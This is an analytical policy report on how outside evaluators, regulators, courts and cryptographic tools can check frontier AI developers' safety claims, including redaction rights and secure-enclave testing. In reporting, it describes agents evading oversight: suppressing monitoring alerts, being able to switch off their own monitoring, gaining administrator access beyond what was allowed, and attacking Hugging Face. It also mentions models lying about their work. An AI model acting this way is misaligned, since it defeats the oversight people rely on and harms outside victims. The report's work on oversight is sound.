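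Trahan's office had said that the original bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The rewrite would override only state laws that are less strict. This limit may matter as much as the audit rules, because a weak federal law that replaced stricter state ones could leave examiners with less power than they have now. The rewrite would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

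The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no comparable force because no court can enforce it. The companies that signed it on 29 September promised internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee safety. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as support for these commitments. But Gestión's *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa* notes that the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

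Under such a pledge, OpenAI could restrict access to internal messages and staff, and researchers criticised those restrictions to NPR. The June draft would have given auditors a legal right to see records and interview staff.

| Arrangement | Can the developer refuse? | Who examines the evidence | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US institutes | Yes | Government testers | Operating, but the US center has stopped publishing |
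| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | It can refuse to sign the Code, but not to obey the Act | The Commission, experts it appoints, and evaluators the developer chooses | Commission able to enforce since 2 August |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | A third party the developer hires | Annual audits start in 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | A state office, using developers' disclosures | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
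| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Yes, because they do not require an audit | Private verifiers and auditors under state rules | State preparing criteria and a registry |
| California's November proposals | No | Licensed verifiers, perhaps assigned by the state | Awaiting legislation |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Independent verification organizations | In committee, with a rewrite under way |
| White House Accord | Yes | An outside auditor or evaluator | Signed, with no announced system of oversight |

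### Who hears about an unresolved problem

An examiner also needs to know whom to tell when a developer does not fix a serious problem. Suppose an examiner finds that a company's agents can switch off their own monitoring, but the engineers who run the system disagree about the danger and keep running it.

The evaluator can first warn a senior employee responsible for safety, who understands the system and may be able to stop the agents within hours. But that employee may have approved the monitoring, or may answer to an executive who wants to launch on time. An evaluator with no one else to warn could repeat the warning for weeks without anyone outside management knowing.

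The board, or a safety committee within it, can overrule the executives. The board committee promised in the Accord could give evaluators a regular point of contact, if they can reach it without management's permission. But directors may not know enough to judge a technical dispute, and they also have a duty to the company's owners. They might reasonably ask for a second opinion while the agents keep running.

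A public authority can also protect people outside the company by alerting victims and asking other developers whether their systems have the same fault. When OpenAI's agents affected an Australian government website in June, a warning to OpenAI's own board would not have helped the Australians secure it. Under a voluntary arrangement, an evaluator who told the government might break a confidentiality agreement, but a law can override that agreement or require the disclosure.

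Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators raise faults first with a named senior employee, then with the board or another oversight body. This order suits faults that the company is willing to repair. For other faults, evaluators would need a deadline at each stage and permission to go to a government when it passes. Without a deadline, a company can keep an evaluator waiting by saying that it is still considering the matter.

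California's proposal would shorten this route by giving regulators the verifiers' unredacted findings directly. A verifier would no longer have to decide whether a dispute was serious enough to justify bypassing the company. But employees may speak less freely to someone whose notes could end up with a regulator. The proposal would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Embedded evaluators might still need separate protection, because an evaluator that takes no payment from the developer may be neither a contractor nor a former employee.

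The proposal would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. That would warn other possible victims sooner, but it might not stop an attack in progress. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and a reporting deadline has no effect until the company discovers the incident.

The state would also gain a way to act on a warning. Officials could order a developer to halt a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of humans losing control. According to UA.News, the order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that dealt with the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. Verifiers who already knew the system would help, because officials could hardly gather compelling evidence from scratch in an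 emergency.

### Evidence through the courts

Litigation offers a third route to private evidence, besides an agreement with the developer and routine regulatory access. The office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, and Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. If the case proceeds, each side can also demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. A judge can keep trade secrets sealed, but much of what the parties file becomes public.

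California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also claims that OpenAI's safety promises misled the public. In ruling on that second claim, a court would be doing something much like testing the company's safety claims.

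California's complaint against OpenAI says the company told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical internal systems at OpenAI. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

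OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). But California claims in its complaint that the full extent of the alleged violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency."

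The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 reported cases as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant. A court might count violations differently, but for a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

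A lawsuit can expose evidence that a company would not have volunteered, but it usually starts after something has gone wrong and can take years. The parties may also settle before the most useful evidence becomes public. And a court decides whether a company broke the law, but a company may have poor safeguards without breaking the law.

Litigation can also discourage developers from disclosing their failures. Bonta's complaint cites findings that OpenAI itself published, including its report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. Other developers may respond by publishing less. Mandatory reporting would reduce that temptation, because a company could no longer avoid legal trouble by staying silent.

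### Doubts about government

Governments may not have the people to do this work. Evaluators need expertise in subjects from cybersecurity to mental health, according to Jefferson Public Radio's description of guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues. A center with $10 million a year will struggle to compete with AI companies for such people. A public authority doesn't have to do every test itself. California would license private verifiers, and the Commission can appoint outside experts. But the authority still needs enough skilled staff to notice when a verifier has done a poor job.

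Political pressure is harder to answer, because an official who can force a developer to open its systems can also misuse the information. The changes at CAISI have prompted this worry in Washington. It also applies in California, where Newsom wants new powers over AI companies and is widely expected to run for president. A statute can reduce the danger by giving the head of an authority a fixed term, guaranteeing the authority's budget and requiring it to publish. Having several authorities also helps, because a White House that silenced the US center could not stop the European Commission from examining the same model.

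Critics can also point out that a public authority may withhold information from the public. The EU's Model Reports are confidential, and California exempts important safety reports from its public records law. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, August 2026) described a federal process that could influence AI development while many of its details stayed confidential.

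An authority can still reduce risk without publishing its findings. Suppose 200 of 1,000 safety claims are false, and an authority finds the fault in 70% of the false claims and makes the developer repair 80% of those. The repairs make 112 of the false claims true and leave 88 false, so the share of false claims falls from 20% to about 9%.

The public would need to know how well the authority works before relying on the 9%. If the authority found faults equally often but got developers to repair only 10% of them, 186 false claims would remain. Without revealing trade secrets, the authority could publish how many examinations it carried out, how many serious faults it found and how many of those faults developers repaired. Independent inspectors could check those totals. This would give the public some evidence that the system works, but little information about any one model.

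Legal duties can also produce box-ticking. O'Shaughnessy argues that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, expects strong requirements to prevent tests that companies run for show. They may be thinking of different companies. A developer that already wants to find its faults could become more defensive under a legal audit, while one that would otherwise do little could improve. Lawmakers could keep some of the benefits of both approaches by setting a compulsory minimum and leaving evaluators free to investigate further.

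A law that waits for mature standards could also miss the period when it is most needed, if Wiblin is right about the timing in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. He thinks full recursive self-improvement might become possible as early as next summer and wants limits in place within nine months. Illinois' first audits would miss that deadline, and California will not publish its criteria for verifiers until the spring.

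Legislators can save time by requiring access and incident reports now and letting an authority or its verifiers write the tests later, updating them as models change. California's proposed shutdown power similarly sets a threshold of danger without prescribing a particular test. But broad powers give officials more room for mistakes and abuse, so this faster approach relies more on the courts and on limits such as the least-restrictive-measure rule.

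## How each channel treats confidential material

Advocates of public disclosure and of private review both accept that developers must keep some material secret. They disagree about whether a developer can protect that material without also hiding what outsiders need to judge its safety claims. The answer depends largely on why the material is secret and who decides what to remove.

### Reasons for secrecy

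A reason to keep something from the public is not always a reason to keep it from a trusted intermediary.

| Reason for secrecy | Example | Withhold from the public? | Withhold from an intermediary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | A model's correct instructions for growing a pathogen | Yes, but not the fact that the model could give them | No, if the intermediary can handle them safely |
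| Security weakness | A way for agents to avoid monitoring | Until the developer has fixed it | No |
| Trade secret | A training method that rivals lack | Usually, but not its effect on safety | Only if it has no bearing on the claim |
| Personal and customer data | Users' conversations with a model | Yes, except for totals and anonymised examples | Mostly, since samples without names are often enough |
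| Legal privilege | A lawyer's advice on whether to report an incident | Yes | Yes, but not the facts of the incident |
| Embarrassment | A test that the company promised and then skipped | No | No |

The case for keeping material from the public is strongest for dangerous knowledge, because publishing it puts outsiders at risk and can't be undone. But a developer can still report that its model produced dangerous instructions without publishing them.

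Legal privilege protects what a company and its lawyers say to each other, but not the underlying facts. A company can lose that protection by showing the advice to an outsider, so it has a fair reason to withhold the advice even from an evaluator it trusts. But a company could also run its incident investigations through its lawyers and then treat the whole record as privileged. An evaluator would still need the logs and the engineers' own accounts.

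Trade secrets are the hardest confidential material to handle. The Reuters article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* quoted a person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies, who said that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, details of how a company trained a model would help a competitor, but they are also evidence about whether the training encouraged the model to deceive people.

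Few developers will admit to withholding a result because it is embarrassing, and they can call it a trade secret or a security risk instead. One way to test such a claim is to ask whether the company would have published the same detail if it had been good news. If a company announces that attackers got past its filters in 1% of attempts, it can't easily claim a year later that a figure of 20% is too sensitive to publish.

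OpenAI has accepted a version of this rule for Apollo's work. It may withhold information from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it is technically difficult, but not simply because it is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026). Apollo can only partly check whether OpenAI follows the rule. If OpenAI asks it to redact material it has already seen, Apollo can tell whether the removed passages are always unfavourable, but it can't verify OpenAI's reasons for withholding material it never sees.

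Material can also stay confidential after the reason for withholding it is gone. Developers can fix most security weaknesses, and rivals eventually discover many trade secrets for themselves. In one contract excerpt from OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), a researcher's duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. An agreement could similarly set an end date for each redaction and require the developer to justify any extension.

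### Who sees the secret

A developer that publishes its own evidence decides alone what to leave out. A law can require it to mark and justify each redaction, as California's does, but readers still can't tell whether the justification is true.

A rule about redactions would not cover evidence that was never in the text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes an example. Anthropic's argument relied substantially on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used its models, but the company published only summaries of the results. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic. But Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not review whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate.

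An intermediary can examine unpublished evidence and tell readers how much its conclusions depend on it. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, METR tried to indicate wherever such evidence had informed its conclusions, so readers would know which parts they couldn't check.

The drawback of private access is that a second organisation also holds the developer's secrets. METR describes its precautions in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). It sorts information into six levels, from public to known only to the people on one project. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating that model can prompt it or read its answers. New employees practise handling sensitive questions in mock interviews. METR warns them that even denying access to a model can reveal information, because outsiders can use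 such denials to work out which models METR does have access to. It also warns them against betting on public prediction markets on topics they may have inside knowledge of.

In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave them access to public models, and they ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security (METR, 2026). It believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but outsiders have only METR's own account to rely on.

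Reuters reports that developers also worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals. One person told Reuters that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch embedded evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Both would reduce the risk of leaks. But an employee who watches everything an evaluator reads will also learn which problems the evaluator is investigating, and the ban will make it harder to notice when one developer lacks a safeguard that another has.

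METR's rules also bar its staff from commenting informally on a company based on non-public information. Outside official communications, METR asks them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no laboratory has a model close to doing a certain task. These limits protect developers from staff hinting at confidential information. They also mean that what the public learns from METR comes almost entirely through its official reports, so it matters a great deal who controls the content of those reports.

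### What evaluators can report

The public may never learn what a private review found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains, for example, that METR had no right to disclose findings from its 2023 pilots outside the companies, although some of its findings about GPT-4 did become public.

The developer or the evaluator may instead announce only that a review took place. This shows that the developer gave the evaluator access. But readers may assume the developer passed, even if the evaluator found serious faults, so the announcement can do more harm than saying nothing.

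A summary gives the main conclusions without most of the evidence. After METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in July and August 2026, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Publishing only a summary makes sense while attackers or agents could still exploit the weaknesses. Once the developer has fixed them, there is less reason to withhold the full report.

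A detailed report describes the work's methods, evidence and limits, so readers can check whether the conclusions follow. Because this format is also the most likely to contain confidential material, developers who agree to such a report usually want the right to redact it.

### How a redaction right works

Suppose an evaluator finds that a change in training made a model less honest. The evaluator writes in its draft that the model went from admitting 80% of its mistakes to admitting 50% in the third week of training, after the developer began rewarding it for short answers.

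The evaluator sends the draft to the developer before publication. The developer has a set period to mark confidential passages and name the ground in the agreement that covers each one. In this case, the developer marks the reward for short answers and the date as trade secrets.

The evaluator checks whether the ground for confidentiality applies. It can also suggest wording that protects the secret but keeps the finding, such as "after a change in rewards that was not meant to affect honesty". This would still show readers that an ordinary change had an unexpected effect, without revealing much to rivals about the training method.

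In Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, unresolved disputes go first to a contact person at the company and then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

The evaluator then publishes the report without the disputed passage and, if the agreement allows, explains how the omission affects its conclusions. It may also give the full version to someone else. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, so at least some people outside the company's management can compare the two versions.

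A right to approve publication gives the developer much more power than a right to redact. A developer with a redaction right can remove the passages the agreement covers, but the rest of the report comes out even if the developer objects. If publication requires the developer's approval, it can block the whole report by refusing or by never replying.

Under terms OpenAI published in 2025, suppliers who tested unreleased models needed the company's written approval before publishing their research. Confidential information included the models' outputs, anything the supplier created or discovered by using them, and the terms of the agreement. An evaluator would therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to tell readers how the agreement restricted the evaluator's reporting.

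OpenAI described its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, and pointed to published work by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular. Evaluators could therefore publish under the approval rule, but readers could not know whether OpenAI had turned down other reports. A developer can also correct factual errors by commenting on a draft, without the power to stop its publication.

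### The fight over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that evaluators should be able to release key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

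Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. While new evaluators learned how its models worked, it reserved the right to comment on their reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

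Reuters did not name its sources, but their account and the companies' replies can both be largely true. The negotiations changed within days, and Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. Timely publication matters because a developer could leave a report intact but withhold it until after the launch it was meant to inform.

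Anthropic announced the next day that METR could publish without its approval. METR responded that its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work", according to an updated Reuters story.

A developer can also influence a report without redacting anything. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A statement about redactions would not reveal that an evaluator had moved a worrying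 result from the first page to the tenth. Evaluators could make such changes visible by publishing the developer's comments on the draft, with any secrets removed.

### The agreements compared

METR has published the terms of its joint assessment of four developers, and Transluce has published the terms of its pilot. The terms for Anthropic's evaluators come from Reuters and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The terms for OpenAI's other assessors come from Mowshowitz, Infobae and ITPro. A dash marks a term that neither side is known to have made public.

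| Arrangement | What the evaluator may see | Who approves publication | Permitted redactions | May it say that a redaction mattered? | Results about internal-only models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI) | Each company's most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought; non-public information on their abilities, use and monitoring | METR, but each company approves the non-public facts about itself | Any non-public information about the company | Yes | Allowed, if the company approves the non-public facts |
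| Anthropic, tier one (including SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, tier two | More information than in tier one | The evaluator | Grounds not public | It can challenge redactions publicly | – |
| Anthropic, tier three (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, but not customer data, privileged information or model architecture | METR | Narrow categories such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of architecture | Yes, without revealing the withheld material | – |
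| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Relevant code, training data, records of training and checkpoints, for agreed models, periods and questions | Apollo, subject to redactions | Confidential information, including supporting evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Yes | – |
| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | – | – | – | – |
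| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | Transluce, subject to redactions | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, if it meaningfully affected the conclusions | Banned |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals during training | Goodfire will publish findings, but the approval terms are not public | – | – | – |

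The companies in METR's joint assessment could not veto its public report, but they could leave without the public finding out. METR let each participant withdraw at any point before the participant approved the non-public information about itself. Four companies stayed until the end, but the public could not have known if a fifth had seen its private report and left. METR sent the participants a draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information. It acknowledges that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

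Under its tiered system, Anthropic gives the most freedom to the evaluator it knows best. SecureBio is in the first tier, even though it has already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, a subject that often justifies secrecy. A narrow right to remove dangerous details would meet that need without giving Anthropic a veto over SecureBio's conclusions. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

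METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research redacts commercially sensitive material about the causes of the speed-up, which doesn't seem to fit the table's categories of customer data, legal advice and model architecture. The investigation had been going on for months, so it may have begun under different terms. Or Anthropic's agreement with METR may allow redactions on grounds that nobody has reported. Publishing the complete list of grounds for redaction would settle the question.

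At OpenAI, Transluce will examine at least one model that the company uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about that model. OpenAI has reason to keep an unreleased model's abilities secret, since they would show rivals how far it has progressed. But the ban also covers results that wouldn't reveal this, such as whether the model lied about its work. OpenAI's employees and systems are already exposed to the model, and its agents may affect outsiders too. A narrower rule could let Transluce report the behaviour of "an unreleased model" without giving its name or test scores. The Safety and Security Committee will at least receive the results.

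If Transluce asks for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it and can refuse in order to withhold confidential material. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

Apollo has a similar right over information it learns in conversation. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may not publish anything based on discussions with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report that the company had declined to make a statement relevant to Apollo's conclusion about monitoring.

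### What a reader can conclude from a redaction

In the earlier example of the model that became less willing to admit its mistakes, the redacted public version states only that the share of mistakes it admitted fell from 80% to 50% after a change in training. The evaluator concludes that the change caused the fall, but readers can't judge that conclusion because the developer might have changed something else in the same week. They also can't tell whether other companies use the same reward and should expect the same problem.

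If the evaluator states that the redaction was material, the reader knows that the conclusion about the cause depends on hidden evidence. The fall is still public, and the reader can assess it if the report explains how the evaluator counted mistakes. The reader has to trust the evaluator about the cause or wait for someone else with access to confirm it. A material redaction could also hide evidence in the developer's favor, such as a record that it noticed the problem and removed the reward a day later.

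METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about the company's risk. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore know METR's conclusion on one of the report's most important questions but can't check its reasoning.

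If the evaluator states that the redaction was not material, it is claiming that the published argument is strong enough without the missing detail. Readers can partly test that claim. In the example, the public text shows that the fall came after the change, but not that the change caused it, so a critic could fairly reply that either the missing detail mattered or the evaluator has claimed too much.

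Such a statement also covers only the conclusions the evaluator chose to draw. A detail unimportant for judging one model could be very important to another developer that uses the same reward. In its joint assessment, METR noted redactions explicitly only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this a subjective judgement.

If an evaluator's report doesn't mention redactions, that is evidence that there were none only if the evaluator was allowed to disclose them. Suppose that 30 of every 100 reports contain a material redaction, and that evaluators who are allowed to disclose this do so in 27 of the 30 cases. Of the 73 reports that don't mention redactions, three contain a material one, or about 4%. If the developer forbids evaluators to mention redactions, none of the 100 reports mentions them, and 30% contain a material one. METR and Redwood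 worked under a restriction of this kind when they tested OpenAI's monitoring. They could not independently disclose the company's redactions, although CNA reports that they expect more transparency in future.

If a reader doesn't know which rule applied, and half of all evaluators are allowed to mention redactions, the chance that a report mentioning none has a material redaction is about 19%. Developers could show which rule applied by publishing the redaction clause of each agreement, which would reveal nothing about how they build their models.

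## Technical methods for checking a claim without revealing the material

A reader of a redacted document has to take someone else's word for what was removed. Some computer scientists want to replace part of that trust by having a computer run an agreed test on the secret material and release only the result, with evidence that it ran only that test.

Suppose an evaluator has written 1,000 requests for dangerous help and keeps them private. A developer wants to publish the share that its private model refuses. Ordinarily, one side has to take a risk. If the evaluator sends the requests to the developer's servers, the developer can read them. If the developer sends the evaluator a copy of the model, the evaluator could leak it or have it stolen. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes this as the trade-off that high-stakes outside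 tests have required until now.

The evaluator has good reason to keep the requests secret, because a developer that had seen them could train its model to refuse those 1,000 while still answering similar ones. This can also happen by accident if the requests end up in the training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. A government evaluator may have a further reason for secrecy, because its requests could reveal classified knowledge of weapons.

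### Running the test in protected hardware

A secure enclave is a shielded environment inside a computer. The computer's chips encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign messages. Anyone can use the manufacturer's certificates to check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

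The chip also signs a list of hashes of the software running in the enclave. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. This signed list, called a hardware attestation, lets people check remotely what software will handle their data before they send any.

In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the test of the 1,000 requests would go like this:

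1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the requests and the code that analyses the answers.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but can't look inside.
3. Each side asks for a hardware attestation and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects. The request includes a new random number that has to appear in the reply, so nobody can pass off an old record as a current one.
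4. Both sides send their code and data to the enclave in encrypted form.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can hide passages that contain secrets, but the hidden passages may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the result to the recipients they agreed on and shuts down.

The evaluator might learn that the model refused 992 of the 1,000 requests without seeing the model's parameters or revealing the requests to the developer. Both parties would still have to trust that the chip manufacturer and the cloud provider do not work together against them, and that the software in the enclave has no serious flaw. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, for example by inferring secrets from the timing of a chip's operations.

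The two sides in this procedure decide who receives the result, so the public has no guarantee of seeing it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the enclave publishes the result to a public log, with fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. The developer then serves the model to customers from another enclave, which starts only if the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed record linking it to the tested model and its score.

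### What the trials achieved

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for working with other people's private data, ran an early trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. With everyone on a call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent almost all the rest agreeing on what to run.

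The trial that Google announced in August 2026 used real confidential material. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The prompts came from the unreleased part of AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. AVERI staff decrypted and judged the model's answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts about content harmful in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's parameters, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

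But this trial relied heavily on Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the hardware attestation. AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran the model because some of it was proprietary, and it knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm its fingerprint. Trask and colleagues acknowledge all these weaknesses. Someone who suspected Google of cheating would want the trial repeated on another company's cloud, with code the evaluator could check.

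Trask and colleagues also do not report a score, the number of prompts or a price. Their trial is evidence that two organisations can agree to such a test and carry it out, but it provides no evidence about how safely the model behaves.

Schnabl and colleagues do give costs, but for a much smaller model. They ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a public model with eight billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave could not use graphics chips, the processors that normally run AI models. Running the model there cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, which would take about 15 hours to process, compared with $0.12 and about eight minutes for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. Running the compressed model on ordinary processors outside an enclave cost $2.61, so the lack of graphics chips accounted for a little under half of the extra cost and the enclave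 for the rest.

Newer chips have removed most of the slowdown caused by confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that protection slowed a 229-billion-parameter model by about 1.5% on four graphics chips and about 3% on eight. Unadapted standard software slowed by 30% to 40%. They work at Confidential.ai and did not test whether the protection would withstand an attack.

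Model size remains a constraint. Google's trial used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The eight newer chips have about 1,460 gigabytes between them, enough for a trillion parameters at one byte each, with some room left for the model's working memory. Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need many linked machines, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of encrypting traffic between them.

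Enclaves might also make deeper access easier to grant. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, would let evaluators study signals from a model's internal computations without receiving its parameters, and would control what leaves the enclave. Tinfoil (2026), which supplies such enclaves, has worked with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on a similar design that lets evaluators record and steer a model's activations. Both designs need controls on what leaves the enclave, because someone who could export unlimited activations might learn a good deal about how the developer built the model.

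### Committing to something in advance

A developer can publish a dated fingerprint, which cryptographers call a commitment, of a model, test plan or result that it isn't ready to show. To make the fingerprint, it adds a long random number to the file and runs a calculation on the two together. Later, it shows the file and the random number to the public, or only to an auditor, who repeats the calculation. If the fingerprints match, the file has not changed since that date.

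The random number stops people from guessing short secrets. A score from 0 to 100 with one decimal place has only 1,001 possible values, so without the random number, anyone could calculate the fingerprint of each value and see which one matched.

In the example, the developer would commit to its model before receiving the requests. If it then trained the model to refuse them and submitted the new version, the fingerprint would no longer match. The evaluator could also commit to its requests and scoring rules, so the developer could later check that nobody had changed them after seeing the answers. But the developer would still read the requests when it ran the test, and the evaluator would have to trust that the answers came from the model with the published fingerprint.

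Commitments are more useful for documents that a developer wants to keep private for a while. A developer could commit to a confidential test plan, including its pass mark, and an auditor could later check that the developer had not lowered the mark after a bad result. A commitment could also support California's rule that developers keep the unredacted text of their safety documents for five years. If a developer published a fingerprint of the full text alongside the redacted version, an investigator could confirm that the developer had not edited the full text since.

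A commitment takes almost no resources to make, but a developer can get round it by committing to five different plans and later revealing only the one that suits it. A public log of every commitment under the developer's name would at least show that the other four existed. A commitment also can't show that a document is accurate, since a company can just as easily commit to a false result.

### Proving a score without showing the model

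A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind sceptic who doubts that they differ. The sceptic hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. A person who sees the colours can always tell him whether he swapped them. Someone bluffing would be right half the time, and would get through 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. After enough rounds, the sceptic is convinced that the balls differ, but he never learns which is red.

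A developer could use the same idea to prove a test score. Let *W* be the model's parameters, *r* a random number and *H* the function that calculates fingerprints. The developer first publishes the commitment *c* = *H*(*W*, *r*). The evaluator then supplies a test *T*, the developer runs it, and the model gets a score *s*. Software translates the whole calculation into a very long list of equations, and the developer uses the intermediate values to produce a proof that it knows some *W* and *r* for which both of these hold:

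*H*(*W*, *r*) = *c* and score(*W*, *T*) = *s*

Anyone with *c*, *T* and *s* can check the proof, usually with far less computation than the developer needed to produce it. They learn that the model with that fingerprint earned that score, and nothing more about its parameters. They have to trust the mathematics and the software that translated the model into equations, but not a chip manufacturer or a cloud provider. The proof can cover the scoring only if a program does it. If people judge the answers, as AVERI's staff did, the proof can show which answers the model gave but not that the judges were right.

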